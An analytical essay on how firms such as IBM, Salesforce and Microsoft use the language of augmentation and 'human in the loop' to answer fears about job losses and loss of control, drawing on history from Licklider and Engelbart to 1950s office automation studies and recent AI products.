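# How Companies Use the Promise of Augmentation to Answer Fears About AI

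## What augmentation means and which fears it answers

In computing, augmentation means using a machine to make a person more capable at a task the person still does and directs. The idea began as a research programme around 1960. Companies also use it to reassure people. Since the 1950s, firms that make or buy computers have faced two fears: that machines will take people's jobs and that people will lose control of the machines. They have replied that the machine only assists and a human stays in charge.

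In July 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said that "AI augments people" and that he did not know if it necessarily replaces them (Kahn, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass*, 2025). Weeks later he said on a podcast that he had cut customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Burleigh, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*, 2025). A few definitions help explain why the two statements do not strictly contradict each other.

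### One query, handled in different ways

Suppose a customer writes to a shop because it charged her card twice. With augmentation, a clerk reads the message while software finds the two payments, brings up the refund policy and suggests wording. The clerk works out what happened, writes the reply and issues the refund. The work is still the clerk's, but she gets through more messages than she could alone.

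Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. Here the shop uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. The agent reads the message, checks the payments, refunds one and writes back. No employee sees the exchange unless something goes wrong.

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. The agent does everything up to issuing the refund, then waits for the clerk to approve it. This arrangement is harder to classify because the clerk still makes the decision, but she mostly checks the agent's work instead of investigating and writing herself. Whether she still directs anything depends on whether she has the time, information and authority to say no. People also use the term loosely for setups where staff watch a dashboard or handle cases the machine passes on.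 Those don't meet the strict definition, because the refund goes out before anyone looks.

Displacement is the loss of work to a machine, through layoffs, unfilled vacancies or people never hired. The term describes what happens to the clerk rather than how the query is handled. Some displacement comes through attrition, when a company shrinks its workforce by not replacing people who leave, so there are no dismissals to count. Salesforce described its cuts partly in these terms. A spokesperson said the company no longer needed to backfill support roles and had moved hundreds of people into other work. Even true augmentation can displace people. If software doubles the number of messages each clerk can handle and the total number of messages stays the same, the shop needs half as many clerks.

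### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work, such as resetting a password or calming an angry caller. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Machines take over tasks, and the effect on jobs depends on how the employer regroups the remaining tasks and on how much work comes in.

Suppose a shop has 100 clerks who each spend 40 per cent of their time on routine questions, and software takes over all of those questions. The remaining work fills 60 jobs. If business stays the same size, the shop can dismiss 40 people or wait for them to leave. If better service attracts customers and the number of queries grows by two-thirds, the shop needs all 100 clerks again. In both cases the manager can truthfully say that the software augments the staff, because everyone still employed handles more customers than before. A worried clerk hears this as a statement about her job,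 but it describes only the tasks of the people who stayed.

The economist David Autor used this distinction to explain why automation has not already wiped out most employment. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), he grants that automation substitutes for labour, "as it is typically intended to do", but argues that tasks a machine cannot take over generally benefit from it. Computers do the routine work that someone can write down as rules, which makes the worker's problem-solving and adaptability more valuable. This is probably the best economic case for taking talk of augmentation at face value. But it concerns employment across an economy, so a clerk whose routine queries have been automated may not get one of the better jobs. The range of tasks that machines can take over also changes. Free-form conversation with an annoyed customer, for example, was fairly safe from automation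 in 2015 but no longer is.

### Licklider, Engelbart and McCarthy

The people who first developed the idea of augmentation wanted to help scientists, officers and other professionals think better, and they had no workforce to reassure.

In the spring and summer of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, logged what he did during the hours he counted as thinking. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of that time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then a few seconds seeing what they showed. He admitted that he had studied only himself. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed giving this preparatory work to computers. Men would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria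 and judge the results. The computer would do the "routinizable work" in between, quickly enough for the two to work together like colleagues.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from an arrangement he saw spreading in large computerised information and control systems. Engineers had tried to automate those systems completely and had fallen short, so operators stayed on to do whatever had proved infeasible to automate. "The men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", he wrote, and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Like symbiosis, they involve a person, a screen and a computer, but they differ in how the designer divides the work. In symbiosis, the designer builds the machine around what the person is good at, whereas in a humanly extended machine the designer automates everything possible and leaves the rest to the person. Whatever the vendor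 calls the product, a clerk who sees only the queries that an AI agent has failed to resolve is in the same position as those operators.

Licklider's founding text of augmentation treated the partnership as temporary, a limit that the slogan "AI augments people" leaves out. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not be able to do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He wrote that men would supply the goals "at least in the early years".

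Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the programme its name in a report for the Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He defined the aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He had in mind diplomats, executives, attorneys, designers and scientists. He treated the person as part of a larger system that also included language, tools, methods and training. The "intelligence amplification" he sought was a property of that whole system, so a computer alone would not produce it. People would also have to learn new ways of working.

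Engelbart's best-known illustration is an architect working at a large screen with a computer he thinks of as his "clerk". As he lays out a building, the computer shows him any view he asks for and calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about it. Later in the same report, a researcher named Joe asks the system to name and define a new concept. The machine runs the process by asking him a series of questions, choosing each one based on his last answer. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat". Engelbart had earlier used "executive" to mean planning, selecting and supervising the steps of a piece of work, roughly the role one would expect the human to keep. Joe did start the process, and he can take the result apart afterwards, though he mentions that the definitions have become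 hard to improve. Engelbart presents this arrangement as an attraction, and Joe likes it. But it means that even in the friendliest version of augmentation, people had varying degrees of control and would happily give some of it up.

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, partly because programs can be tested by whether they work. The researchers also programmed, so better tools would speed up the research that produced them. The people building the tools would be using them, with no employer deciding how many programmers it still needed. In most companies an employer does decide that, which explains much of what happened to the idea after it left the laboratory.

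John McCarthy had the opposite goal. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and hoped to have machines solve "problems now reserved for humans". Fourteen years later, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969), in *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, still had this aim. Their ultimate goal was a computer that could perceive, understand and act in ways then possible only for people. One product was a mechanical arm that could assemble a car's water pump. Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, describes an assembly process with no worker to augment, in which the system finds the pump body by camera, fits the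 gasket and cover over guide pins, drives six screws and checks that the impeller turns.

In an interview for Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), the journalist John Markoff recalls that the two men's laboratories each stood about a mile from Stanford and that the research communities that grew out of them hardly speak to each other. Yet Licklider funded both men, according to *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025), an essay on firms that use the language of partnership to hide automation or harder work.

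The split was also clearer in the stated aims than in the products. McCarthy's laboratory wrote a text editor that became an industry standard, and by Earnest's account dozens of other computer centres used its programming tools. Those tools made programmers more capable, which was Engelbart's goal. Markoff calls it a paradox that the same technologies can extend people's abilities and displace them. The designer's philosophy is therefore of rather little help in judging a company's promise, which requires looking at how the buyer used the machine.

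### Two fears and two replies

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, warned early on about job losses. Markoff recounts that Wiener wrote to American union leaders that software-controlled machines might destroy many of their members' jobs. Wiener also came to believe that engineers might one day design humans out of the future altogether, a larger worry than unemployment.

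Companies answer the fear of losing work with "it augments people" and the fear of losing control with "a human decides". Benioff gave both answers in one interview, saying that employees were "being augmented" and that, because the company's AI reached only about 90 per cent accuracy, "you need the human in the loop". His reason for keeping people is sound for as long as the AI makes these errors, and it puts people in the same position as the operators of Licklider's half-automated systems.

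Evidence that people keep their jobs is not evidence that they keep control, though companies often give the two replies together. The shop with 100 clerks could keep them all but have them approve refunds so quickly that nobody ever refuses one, which would preserve the jobs without giving people control. It could instead let 95 clerks go and give the other five the time and authority to overrule the agent, so that a human does decide but most of the jobs are gone. In either case, the shop could advertise that people remain at the heart of its service. That would be augmentation framing, which means describing a system as a helper to people in order to answer worries about it, whatever the system does in use.

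### How to test a promise

To judge a promise of augmentation, we need to know what the company promised, whether anyone could check it, what the company deployed, and what then happened to the people affected and their authority.

Many promises of augmentation can't be checked. Nothing would count as breaking the promise that "our AI works alongside our people." A company could instead pledge that for three years no clerk will lose her job or any pay because of the software, and that no refund above a stated sum will go out without a named clerk's approval. An outsider with access to the payroll and the refund log could catch the company breaking that pledge. Fox and Shorey cite existing promises of this kind in Transport Workers Union contracts, under which employers may not lay off bus operators or mechanics, or cut their wages, because of new technology.

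Evidence about deployment comes from the system's settings and the daily routine around it, such as whether the agent can send a reply without a person approving it and how many cases an hour a reviewer must clear. Often one firm makes a system and another uses it, so a vendor can promise in good faith that its product assists workers but have no say over its customers' staffing.

It is hard to establish what happened to the workers. A fair count includes attrition and posts the company never advertised, and it has to allow for cuts the company would have made anyway, in a downturn or after hiring too many people. It is even harder to establish whether reviewers have real authority over the machine. If they almost never overrule it, the machine may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped looking, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone. Fox and Shorey would ask whether a system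 expands what workers can do or merely exposes them to new forms of risk, and a company can do badly on that question even if it keeps every job.

Some companies keep the promise. Others mean it when they make it, but gradually give it up because of competition, better software or new management. Still others never planned to keep it. A kept promise is visible in the staffing figures and the reviewers' decisions. The last two cases can end up looking identical, with a smaller workforce and an approval button that goes unused. Only evidence from the time of the promise can distinguish them, such as budgets, staffing forecasts and whether the first version gave the clerk a real way to refuse. Outsiders seldom see this evidence, and a company may never have had a single intention, since an engineer may sincerely intend to build an assistant while the finance department is already counting the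 savings. The Salesforce case is ambiguous in this way. Benioff's doubts in July about replacement may have been honest. But the company had already announced that it would hire no more support agents, and the figure of 9,000 he gave on the podcast described the department a year earlier, so much of the reduction had probably happened before the interview.

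## How manufacturers and IBM calmed fears of automation in the 1950s and 1960s

Outsiders can learn little about what Salesforce's managers intended, but more evidence survives from the years when American companies bought their first computers. Manufacturers published their reassurances, a historian has studied clippings and press releases in IBM's archives, and government researchers visited 20 offices to find out what had happened to the clerks.

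### Frankenstein or Eli Whitney

*Calling all jobs* (1955), a pamphlet by the National Association of Manufacturers, opens by asking whether the new machines resemble Frankenstein's monster or Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The association, which lobbied for American industry, was writing for people who had read about factories that ran themselves. It explained that a man who sees a machine do the work of 100 men assumes that 100 jobs have gone for good, and then wonders whether machines will "some day destroy us altogether".

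In Mary Shelley's story, a creature rebels against its master, so the fear in the title question is of losing control. The association answered it almost entirely with employment figures. Between 1850 and 1953, by its count, the American population grew sevenfold and the number of workers ninefold, from 7.5 million to 67 million, while the mechanised share of the work rose from 6 to 94 per cent. The association said much less about who would be in charge. It called computers "geniuses of low I.Q.", borrowed the phrase "brainless but bright" from a magazine writer, and told readers that all man had to do was stay smarter than a machine.

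The association was franker about jobs than many companies are now. "Machines do destroy jobs", it wrote, but they create more than they destroy. Its best example was driving. During the 1920s the number of teamsters and draymen, who drove horses, fell by 309,000, while the number of chauffeurs, the census term for commercial drivers of cars and trucks, rose by 887,000. David Autor would make a similar argument sixty years later, with the same gap. The figures don't show whether any teamsters became chauffeurs. The association assured readers that makers of buggy whips grumbled "until they found new and better jobs", but it gave no evidence. It also credited machines with a century of growth, though the country was taking in millions of immigrants during that time.

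Whitney was an odd hero to choose, because his gin made cotton so profitable that Southern planters enslaved many more people to grow it. The machine created work, as the association's theory predicts, but a count of workers doesn't show whether they chose the work or gained anything from it.

The other stories from history make fear of machines look old, violent and mistaken. The association said that in Danzig in 1661 the authorities suppressed a new loom to protect the poor, who then seized the inventor and drowned him in a creek. Six months after the association's account, *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), an article from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), began with the same drowning. A worker who doubted automation in 1955 was therefore likely to be associated with a lynch mob.

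The pamphlet also contains some of the language of augmentation. The association quoted the preacher Henry Ward Beecher, who had called a tool an extension of man's hand. It also quoted a Ford Motor Company statement that automation "conserves manpower, but it does not eliminate men". Ford said it was sparing men the burdens and hazards of industry and giving them jobs that made better use of their brains.

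A manufacturing boss at one of the Big Three carmakers gave a blunter definition that month. The trade magazine American Machinist's *Automation kept quiet in 1954* (2004), which looks back at the magazine's issue of 8 November 1954, quotes him defining automation as "any operation that removes a man from production". He asked the editors to leave his name off it, saying, "We have a labor problem to think of." This is only one man's remark, and the magazine did not identify his company. It is also compatible with Ford's statement, because automating a task does not necessarily eliminate a job, and General Motors was saying at the time that it had 200,000 more employees despite all its new equipment. But the executive clearly thought his own definition would not reassure his workers.

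In the pamphlet, the association predicted more jobs by 1975, a shorter working week and "a general upgrading all along the line". It said industry had a duty to move people around to "dry up temporary pools of unemployment", and that schools had a duty at least as heavy. But no company committed to keeping any particular person, so no worker could have held anyone to the pamphlet's promise.

### IBM and the "quick moron"

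IBM had a more awkward problem, because some of its own researchers were showing that computers could do things people regarded as thinking. Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701 computer and joined McCarthy in proposing the Dartmouth workshop, managed three such projects in the late 1950s. Arthur Samuel's program learned to play checkers, Alex Bernstein's played chess, and one by Herbert Gelernter, a young physicist, proved geometry theorems once a user had entered the givens. The *New York Times* and *Scientific American* covered this work, and the programmers became rather famous.

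The usual account of what happened next comes from Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history that draws on interviews with the early researchers. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University (NCCU) in Taiwan, quotes the main passages. IBM's official reason for letting Bernstein use an expensive computer for chess was that success would show businesspeople that the machine could handle problems as hard as their own. Then stockholders challenged the company's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain why IBM was wasting money on games. The sales executives worried instead that customers would find the machines so "psychologically threatening" that they would refuse to buy them. According to McCorduck, these executives deliberately set out to make the programs seem less threatening, with a hard-sell campaign that pictured the computer as "nothing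 more than a quick moron". The backlash also took up a slogan from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that the machine can do only what we tell it to do. In the NCCU account, Watson lost patience and IBM suspended the AI projects. Gelernter returned to physics and Bernstein became a psychiatrist.

If the account is right, IBM's demonstration was so convincing that it gave managers good reason to fear IBM would next sell a machine that could do their own jobs. The campaign reassured them by disparaging the computer, a cruder approach than the promise of partnership, which IBM made a formal principle for its AI in 2017.

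Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, then a doctoral candidate in history, who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about "electronic brains" in IBM's archives. He concluded that the business-machine industry ran a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to counter the image of the computer as a destroyer of jobs. The campaign is therefore better documented than the phrase "quick moron" or what the sales executives were thinking, neither of which Yood's findings confirm.

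How IBM's AI projects ended is less certain. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, IBM's interest in AI cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for the field. The council gives no motive, however, and adds that work on checkers and chess continued. Accounts of Samuel's career are also hard to reconcile. The NCCU article says he left for IBM's competitors in Europe, but in 1964 *Fortune* described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research. IBM probably did cut back on AI, but the claim that it did so because customers were frightened rests on McCorduck's account. The stockholders' complaint about waste would explain the decision just as well.

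The dates are also evidence that the game-playing programs did not start the whole campaign. The manufacturers' association was joking about machines of low I.Q. in 1954, and it took the phrase "brainless but bright" from an article published in 1953. If IBM's sales executives did settle on "quick moron" a few years later, they were adopting a joke that others had already made.

### Reassurance at the cinema and in *Fortune*

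*The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) dates IBM's efforts to reassure the public to the early 1950s and counts the romantic comedy *Desk Set* (1957) among them. IBM partly sponsored the film and supplied the machines and their operators. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who brings a computer called EMERAC, or "Emmy", into a television network's reference library, where Katharine Hepburn's librarians suspect that it will take their jobs. A computer soon dismisses them all, but it also dismisses the head of the network and Tracy's character, who isn't even on the payroll, and the layoffs turn out to be the machine's mistake. Emmy malfunctions when a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and somebody has to repair it with a bobby pin.

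Ensmenger sums up the message as "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters", which answers both the fear of losing jobs and the fear of losing control. He also points out that the network has put a second EMERAC in its payroll department, and the audience never learns what happened to the people there. Real companies were putting their computers in payroll too, and many of the office workers in the audience had more in common with those unseen clerks than with Hepburn's character.

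*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) gave *Fortune*'s business readers a more serious version. It divided the public's worries into three: computers might cause intolerable unemployment, they might become so intelligent that they left people with a humiliating role, or their tidy answers might tempt people to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Burck dismissed the first worry in a few lines because an earlier article in the series had dealt with it. On the second, he relied mainly on Samuel, whose checkers program by then beat him consistently.

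Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how, and that showing it how takes more understanding than doing the thing oneself. Every advance in machines therefore needs an earlier advance in people, which will keep man, as the originator, on top. His own program is a good reason to doubt this. He understood the routines he had given it for remembering how past positions turned out and for improving how it judged positions, but he still lost to it. Samuel replied that the machine won only through memory, accuracy and speed, by doing in seconds a dull analysis that would take a man years. That may well be true, but a man who needs years to repeat an analysis can't check it before the next move, so Samuel was in no position to overrule the program even though he had written it.

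Samuel made one exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which he said might act independently of people. Researchers were already building devices whose connections grew stronger with each success, as those between neurons seem to. But he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy, but machines have learned by adjusting connections without being one. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now traces the foundations of twenty-first-century AI to neural networks that the company's researchers trained on games.

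Burck took the third fear more seriously. He reported a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler in *Science* that a computer's neat judgments could lead people to skip questions of value, and that military systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything. His first answer, that the existence of such warnings was evidence that men would heed them, was weak. His second, better answer was that competition would punish any company that abdicated responsibility to a machine. That holds while the machine's judgment is clearly worse than a person's. If it is nearly as good and much cheaper, competition favors companies that hand decisions to the machine.

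### The unions' reply

Four days after *American Machinist* printed the anonymous definition, the United Auto Workers opened a two-day conference in Detroit on economics and collective bargaining. The UAW-CIO prepared its report *Automation* (1955) for this conference, which shows that the union treated automation as something to bargain over. Its president, Walter Reuther, did not ask his members to fight the machines, and critics to his left attacked him for calling the machines progress. Reuther and a spokesman for the National Association of Manufacturers are both listed as witnesses in *Automation and Technological Change*, a report of the Congress of 1955–56.

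The manufacturers had already tried to enlist the unions. Their pamphlet quotes Philip Murray, the late president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the auto workers' federation. In 1951 he had said that he knew of no "single, solitary instance" in which a great technological gain had thrown Americans out of work. The two sides were therefore closer than the talk of Frankenstein suggests, but they disagreed about what an employer owed to the people whose work the machine took over.

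The most detailed record of what unions wanted comes from offices. Weinberg (1960), in *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation*, studied 20 large offices for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unions represented the clerks in seven of them, and none of these unions opposed the computer. Officials of one office workers' group expected "relocation of employees and some hardship", and wanted advance notice, training and fair pay for the new jobs. One contract required the company to give 90 days' notice each time it wanted to put more work on the computer, and to state how many workers this would affect. At a railroad, displaced clerks kept the same pay and conditions for up to five years, depending on length of service. Laid-off clerks received benefits for six months to five years, or a lump sum.

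These promises were as checkable as the transport workers' contracts that Fox and Shorey cite, but they were hard to apply. The railroad's terms covered only people displaced by the computer, so the two sides had to negotiate at length over who had lost a job to the computer and who had lost one to slack business. Elsewhere, a company and its union disagreed about how much a retraining clause required management to do, and the union later tried to extend the clause from the first use of the computer to every new one.

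The historian Jason Resnikoff thinks that labour conceded too much by accepting automation as progress. In *Labor's End* (2021) he argues that employers used the word "automation" for many kinds of change, some of which made people work harder or faster instead of replacing them, and that the talk of machines hid this human work. Weinberg's study can't test this argument, because his team did not ask clerks about the changes or measure how fast they worked. A few of its details are consistent with the argument. People had to punch data onto cards for the computers, and one company gave 18 routine clerks a week's training to become keypunch operators. The manufacturers had promised that "patient machines" would take over spirit-deadening tasks, but most of the clerks who stayed in these offices were doing the same type of work a year later.

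### What happened in the 20 offices

The offices made much plainer promises than the pamphlet did. Most told their staff that nobody would lose a job or take a pay cut because of the computer. The chairman of one large insurer signed a statement about its new machine that said "No employee will lose his or her job." A few offices were more careful. One company said it could not guarantee to keep people but would make every effort to place them, and at another the staff heard about the computer through the grapevine.

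Weinberg's team followed 2,808 employees at 18 of the offices from six months before the computer arrived until a year after. All the employees were in units whose work moved to the computer.

| One year after the computer arrived | All | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 1,498 | 1,059 | 439 |
| New position in the same unit | 552 | 460 | 92 |
| Moved to another unit | 279 | 218 | 61 |
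| Moved to the computer unit | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Quit | 328 | 322 | 6 |
| Retired or died | 42 | 3 | 39 |
| On leave | 35 | 34 | 1 |
| Discharged | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Laid off | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 2,808 | 2,164 | 644 |

Only nine of the 2,808 people were laid off, which is about as close as a large employer comes to keeping such a promise. Pay held up too, as nearly a third of those who stayed had moved to a higher grade and only 33 people had moved to a lower one, often keeping their old salary. Weinberg acknowledged that some of the promotions would have happened anyway.

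Over the same period, employment in these units fell by about 25 per cent, or roughly 700 jobs. The offices planned for this and relied on attrition and transfers. It took nearly three years on average to get from the start of the feasibility study to normal running, which left time to stop filling vacancies. Some offices scheduled overtime instead of recruiting. One company that had to fill vacancies during the changeover hired temporary workers, particularly married women, so that permanent staff could have those jobs later. When one insurer moved people into units that were next in line for the computer, it chose women, and men who were likely to be drafted, because it expected them to leave before the machine arrived. Many of those who quit were young women, who Weinberg presumed were leaving to become housewives. Yood says more sharply that companies "relied on marriage and pregnancy"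 to shrink their female staff.

The companies kept their promises, but the work still disappeared. Much of the loss fell on people the offices never hired, who had been promised nothing and could not appear in surveys of employees.

Seniority rules and company policy protected older workers, and more than two-thirds of those aged 45 and over were in the same position a year later, but few moved into the new computer work. The manufacturers were right that machines create better jobs, but in these offices those jobs mostly went to people from outside the units that lost work. The 20 offices created 915 jobs in planning, programming and running the computers, and gave only 52 of them to people from those units. The typical new programmer was a man between 25 and 34 with some college education. Managers described some long-serving clerks as "less adaptable", but the older employees who did get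 computer jobs performed well.

The good result also depended on a strong economy. Weinberg pointed out that he had no comparison group and that business was strong from 1955 to the middle of 1957, when clerks could afford to quit and offices had vacancies for the rest. At one company where business later shrank, some of the people whose work the computer had taken over lost their jobs at the end of 1958. The units he followed held only about 5 per cent of their offices' staff, which made it fairly easy to find people other jobs there. Across 17 of the offices, total employment rose by 7 per cent between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment nationally rose by about 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because the industries differ, but Weinberg took it as a sign that computers were slowing the growth in demand for clerks.

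### What employment did later

The optimists were right about total clerical employment for the next two decades. The United States had about 9.6 million clerical workers in early 1960, by Weinberg's figures, and 18 million by the end of 1979, according to *Workers Face Office Automation*, an article in Science for the People, a radical science magazine unsympathetic to employers. Meanwhile, the number of computers in the country grew from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970. Ensmenger concludes that companies adopted them without displacing workers on a large scale, except in a small number of occupations. Most of the resistance he finds came from managers, who saw that computers were giving other people power.

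One reason clerical work grew is that companies wanted more information as it became cheaper. Eight of Weinberg's offices were producing new reports, such as a weekly measure of efficiency on each job. Another reason is that computers did less than their sellers had promised. They were very good at a few tasks, and one manufacturer cut the time it needed per payslip by 80 per cent. But Yood finds that by the late 1950s they had plainly failed to deliver the rapid gains in office productivity that salesmen had predicted, partly because even routine business decisions were hard to program. This failure helped make the companies' reassurances to their workers come true. As late as 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey, whose report Ensmenger quotes, found that computers had transformed administration and accounting but had "little impact on most companies' key operating and management problems".

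## How the wording reassures people

If McCorduck's account is right, IBM's sales executives reassured customers in the late 1950s by calling the computer a quick moron. That description no longer suited what IBM was selling by 2017, a system that its chief executive said could sometimes spot cancer better than a panel of human experts. Companies now reassure people by praising the machine and presenting it as something that serves them. They rename the technology, give products the job titles of junior colleagues, and talk about tasks when their listeners are worried about jobs. Some speakers also tell workers to fear a colleague who uses the machine, rather than the machine itself.

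### Renaming the technology

In January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented three principles for AI at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The first, in IBM's *Guiding ethics principles for the Cognitive Era*, is that the purpose of the company's AI "is to augment human intelligence". IBM answered the fear of losing control by adding that such systems would not realistically become conscious or gain independent agency, and that the products and processes containing them "will and should remain within human control". It offered less to people afraid of losing work, saying only that it would help students and workers learn the skills for whatever new jobs emerged. The remaining principle, transparency, was the easiest to check, because IBM promised to make clear when it was applying AI and where the main data came from.

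IBM CEO Ginni Rometty preferred to call the technology "cognitive", and she gave two reasons on consecutive days. WRAL TechWire reported that on the Tuesday she said, "we say cognitive, not AI because we are augmenting intelligence". The next day, she described how well IBM's Watson system could detect cancer, and the moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked what humans would do if a computer could do all that. *At Davos, IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Downplays Fears of a Robot Takeover* (Zillman, 2017) reports that she replied with assurances about augmenting human work and said she disliked the term "artificial intelligence" because it "carries some baggage with it".

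Both reasons may have been honest, but only the first commits IBM to a claim about the product, which a customer could test by looking at how much thinking the system leaves to people. The second is about the audience's feelings and would justify the new name for any product.

The principle is also narrower than it sounds. A later version from IBM says the purpose of its AI is to "augment—not replace—human intelligence", but a bank could use IBM's software and employ half as many analysts without contradicting that. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), a press release about Rometty's panel, went further, saying technology must not replace human "opportunity" either. Rometty said openly in Davos that AI would make some jobs obsolete, and around the same time she pledged that IBM would create 25,000 new ones.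 Outsiders could count those jobs, but the pledge was not part of the AI principles.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents American doctors, made a similar change in 2018, when it adopted its first policy on AI under the name "augmented intelligence", which has the same initials. Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) describes this as the "more appropriate term" in health care, because the tools should improve the decisions of doctors and patients. In the AMA's *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician".

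IBM was reassuring its customers and their employees, whereas the AMA represents doctors, whose work AI might take over. The AMA's wording is therefore partly a demand about how developers and hospitals should use the technology. It also describes most current use fairly well. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites an AMA survey in which 39 per cent of the doctors who used AI had it summarise research or standards of care, and only 17 per cent used it to assist with diagnoses.

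"Augmented intelligence" by definition involves a doctor, but doctors may have to find out whether their involvement always leads to better care. eMarketer also reports that health-care experts argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone could deliver better care than doctors working with or without it. They may be wrong, but if they are right about even one kind of decision, the term doesn't describe the best way to make that decision. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

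### Copilots

Microsoft's product name "Copilot" presents AI as a junior partner. Its subsidiary GitHub, where programmers store and share code, launched a programming assistant under that name in 2021, and Microsoft later used the name for assistants in its office software and in Windows. An airliner's copilot is a qualified pilot who answers to the captain, so the name implies that the assistant is capable but the customer is in charge.

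To reassure his colleagues, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz compared AI to an autopilot, which takes over the monotonous parts of flying while a human stays ready to take the controls. In 2017, according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*, he asked a conference audience how many would like to fly in an aeroplane with no human pilot.

Both comparisons make clear who is in command, but not how much of the work the machine does. Captains and copilots usually take turns flying, so even the literal job title doesn't show how the work is divided. GitHub's first Copilot suggested a few lines of code at a time, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. By 2025 GitHub was using the same name for an agent that takes a written assignment, works on it in the background and returns a set of changes for review. The programmer still approves the result, but now checks the code instead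 of writing it.

### Tasks instead of jobs

Rometty told CNBC to "think more about activities changing with the technologies". She said time-consuming research would go faster, leaving people free for what humans do best. Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers* quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying in a talk in Bangkok that for the vast majority of jobs, if 20 to 30 per cent of the work is automated, "the job is going to be there".

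Ng is right that the job survives, but fewer people may hold it, as in the shop that needed only 60 of its 100 clerks. Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024) gives a more extreme example. IBM's marketing chief said that the company's human-resources department had gone from 800 people to 60 because IBM could automate repetitive tasks. Some of the 740 may well have moved to other work at IBM. Still, an employee in that department who heard in 2017 that her activities would change would not have guessed how much it would shrink.

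Talking about tasks instead of whole jobs can be honest, because the distinction greatly affects forecasts. Zillman compares a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from automation with a 2016 estimate of 9 per cent, from a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The lower figure was largely the result of examining the different tasks that people in the same occupation do, instead of treating the whole occupation as automatable or safe. Someone who had read both would have had good reason to tell workers that their jobs were more likely to change than disappear.

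Workers need to know how much of their jobs AI will replace. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has predicted that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Amodei now says AI will replace large parts of jobs instead of whole ones. If those parts are large enough, unemployment could be about the same under both forecasts.

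### "Radiologists who use AI"

At the same conference in November 2017, Langlotz said that AI would never replace radiologists, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton had said in 2016 that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but not yet looked down, because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

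Langlotz later said in an interview with Book (2024) that the line began as a tweet he wrote in 2017. Another radiologist, Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital, said nearly the same thing at a medical imaging meeting that year. In AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, he describes the contest as "man with AI versus man without AI". But the sentence is at least thirty years older than either version. In 1987, when language teachers were trying the first home computers in their classrooms, a specialist named Clifford wrote that computers would not replace teachers, but that "teachers who use computers will eventually replace teachers who don't".

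The line has since spread beyond radiology. *Human, All Too Human?*, a review of AI in medical imaging, suggested it applied to all fields of health care. The economist Richard Baldwin told a World Economic Forum summit in 2023 that "it's somebody using AI that will take your job", and said to Business Insider that he wasn't sure he had coined the phrase. Ng used a version of it in Bangkok.

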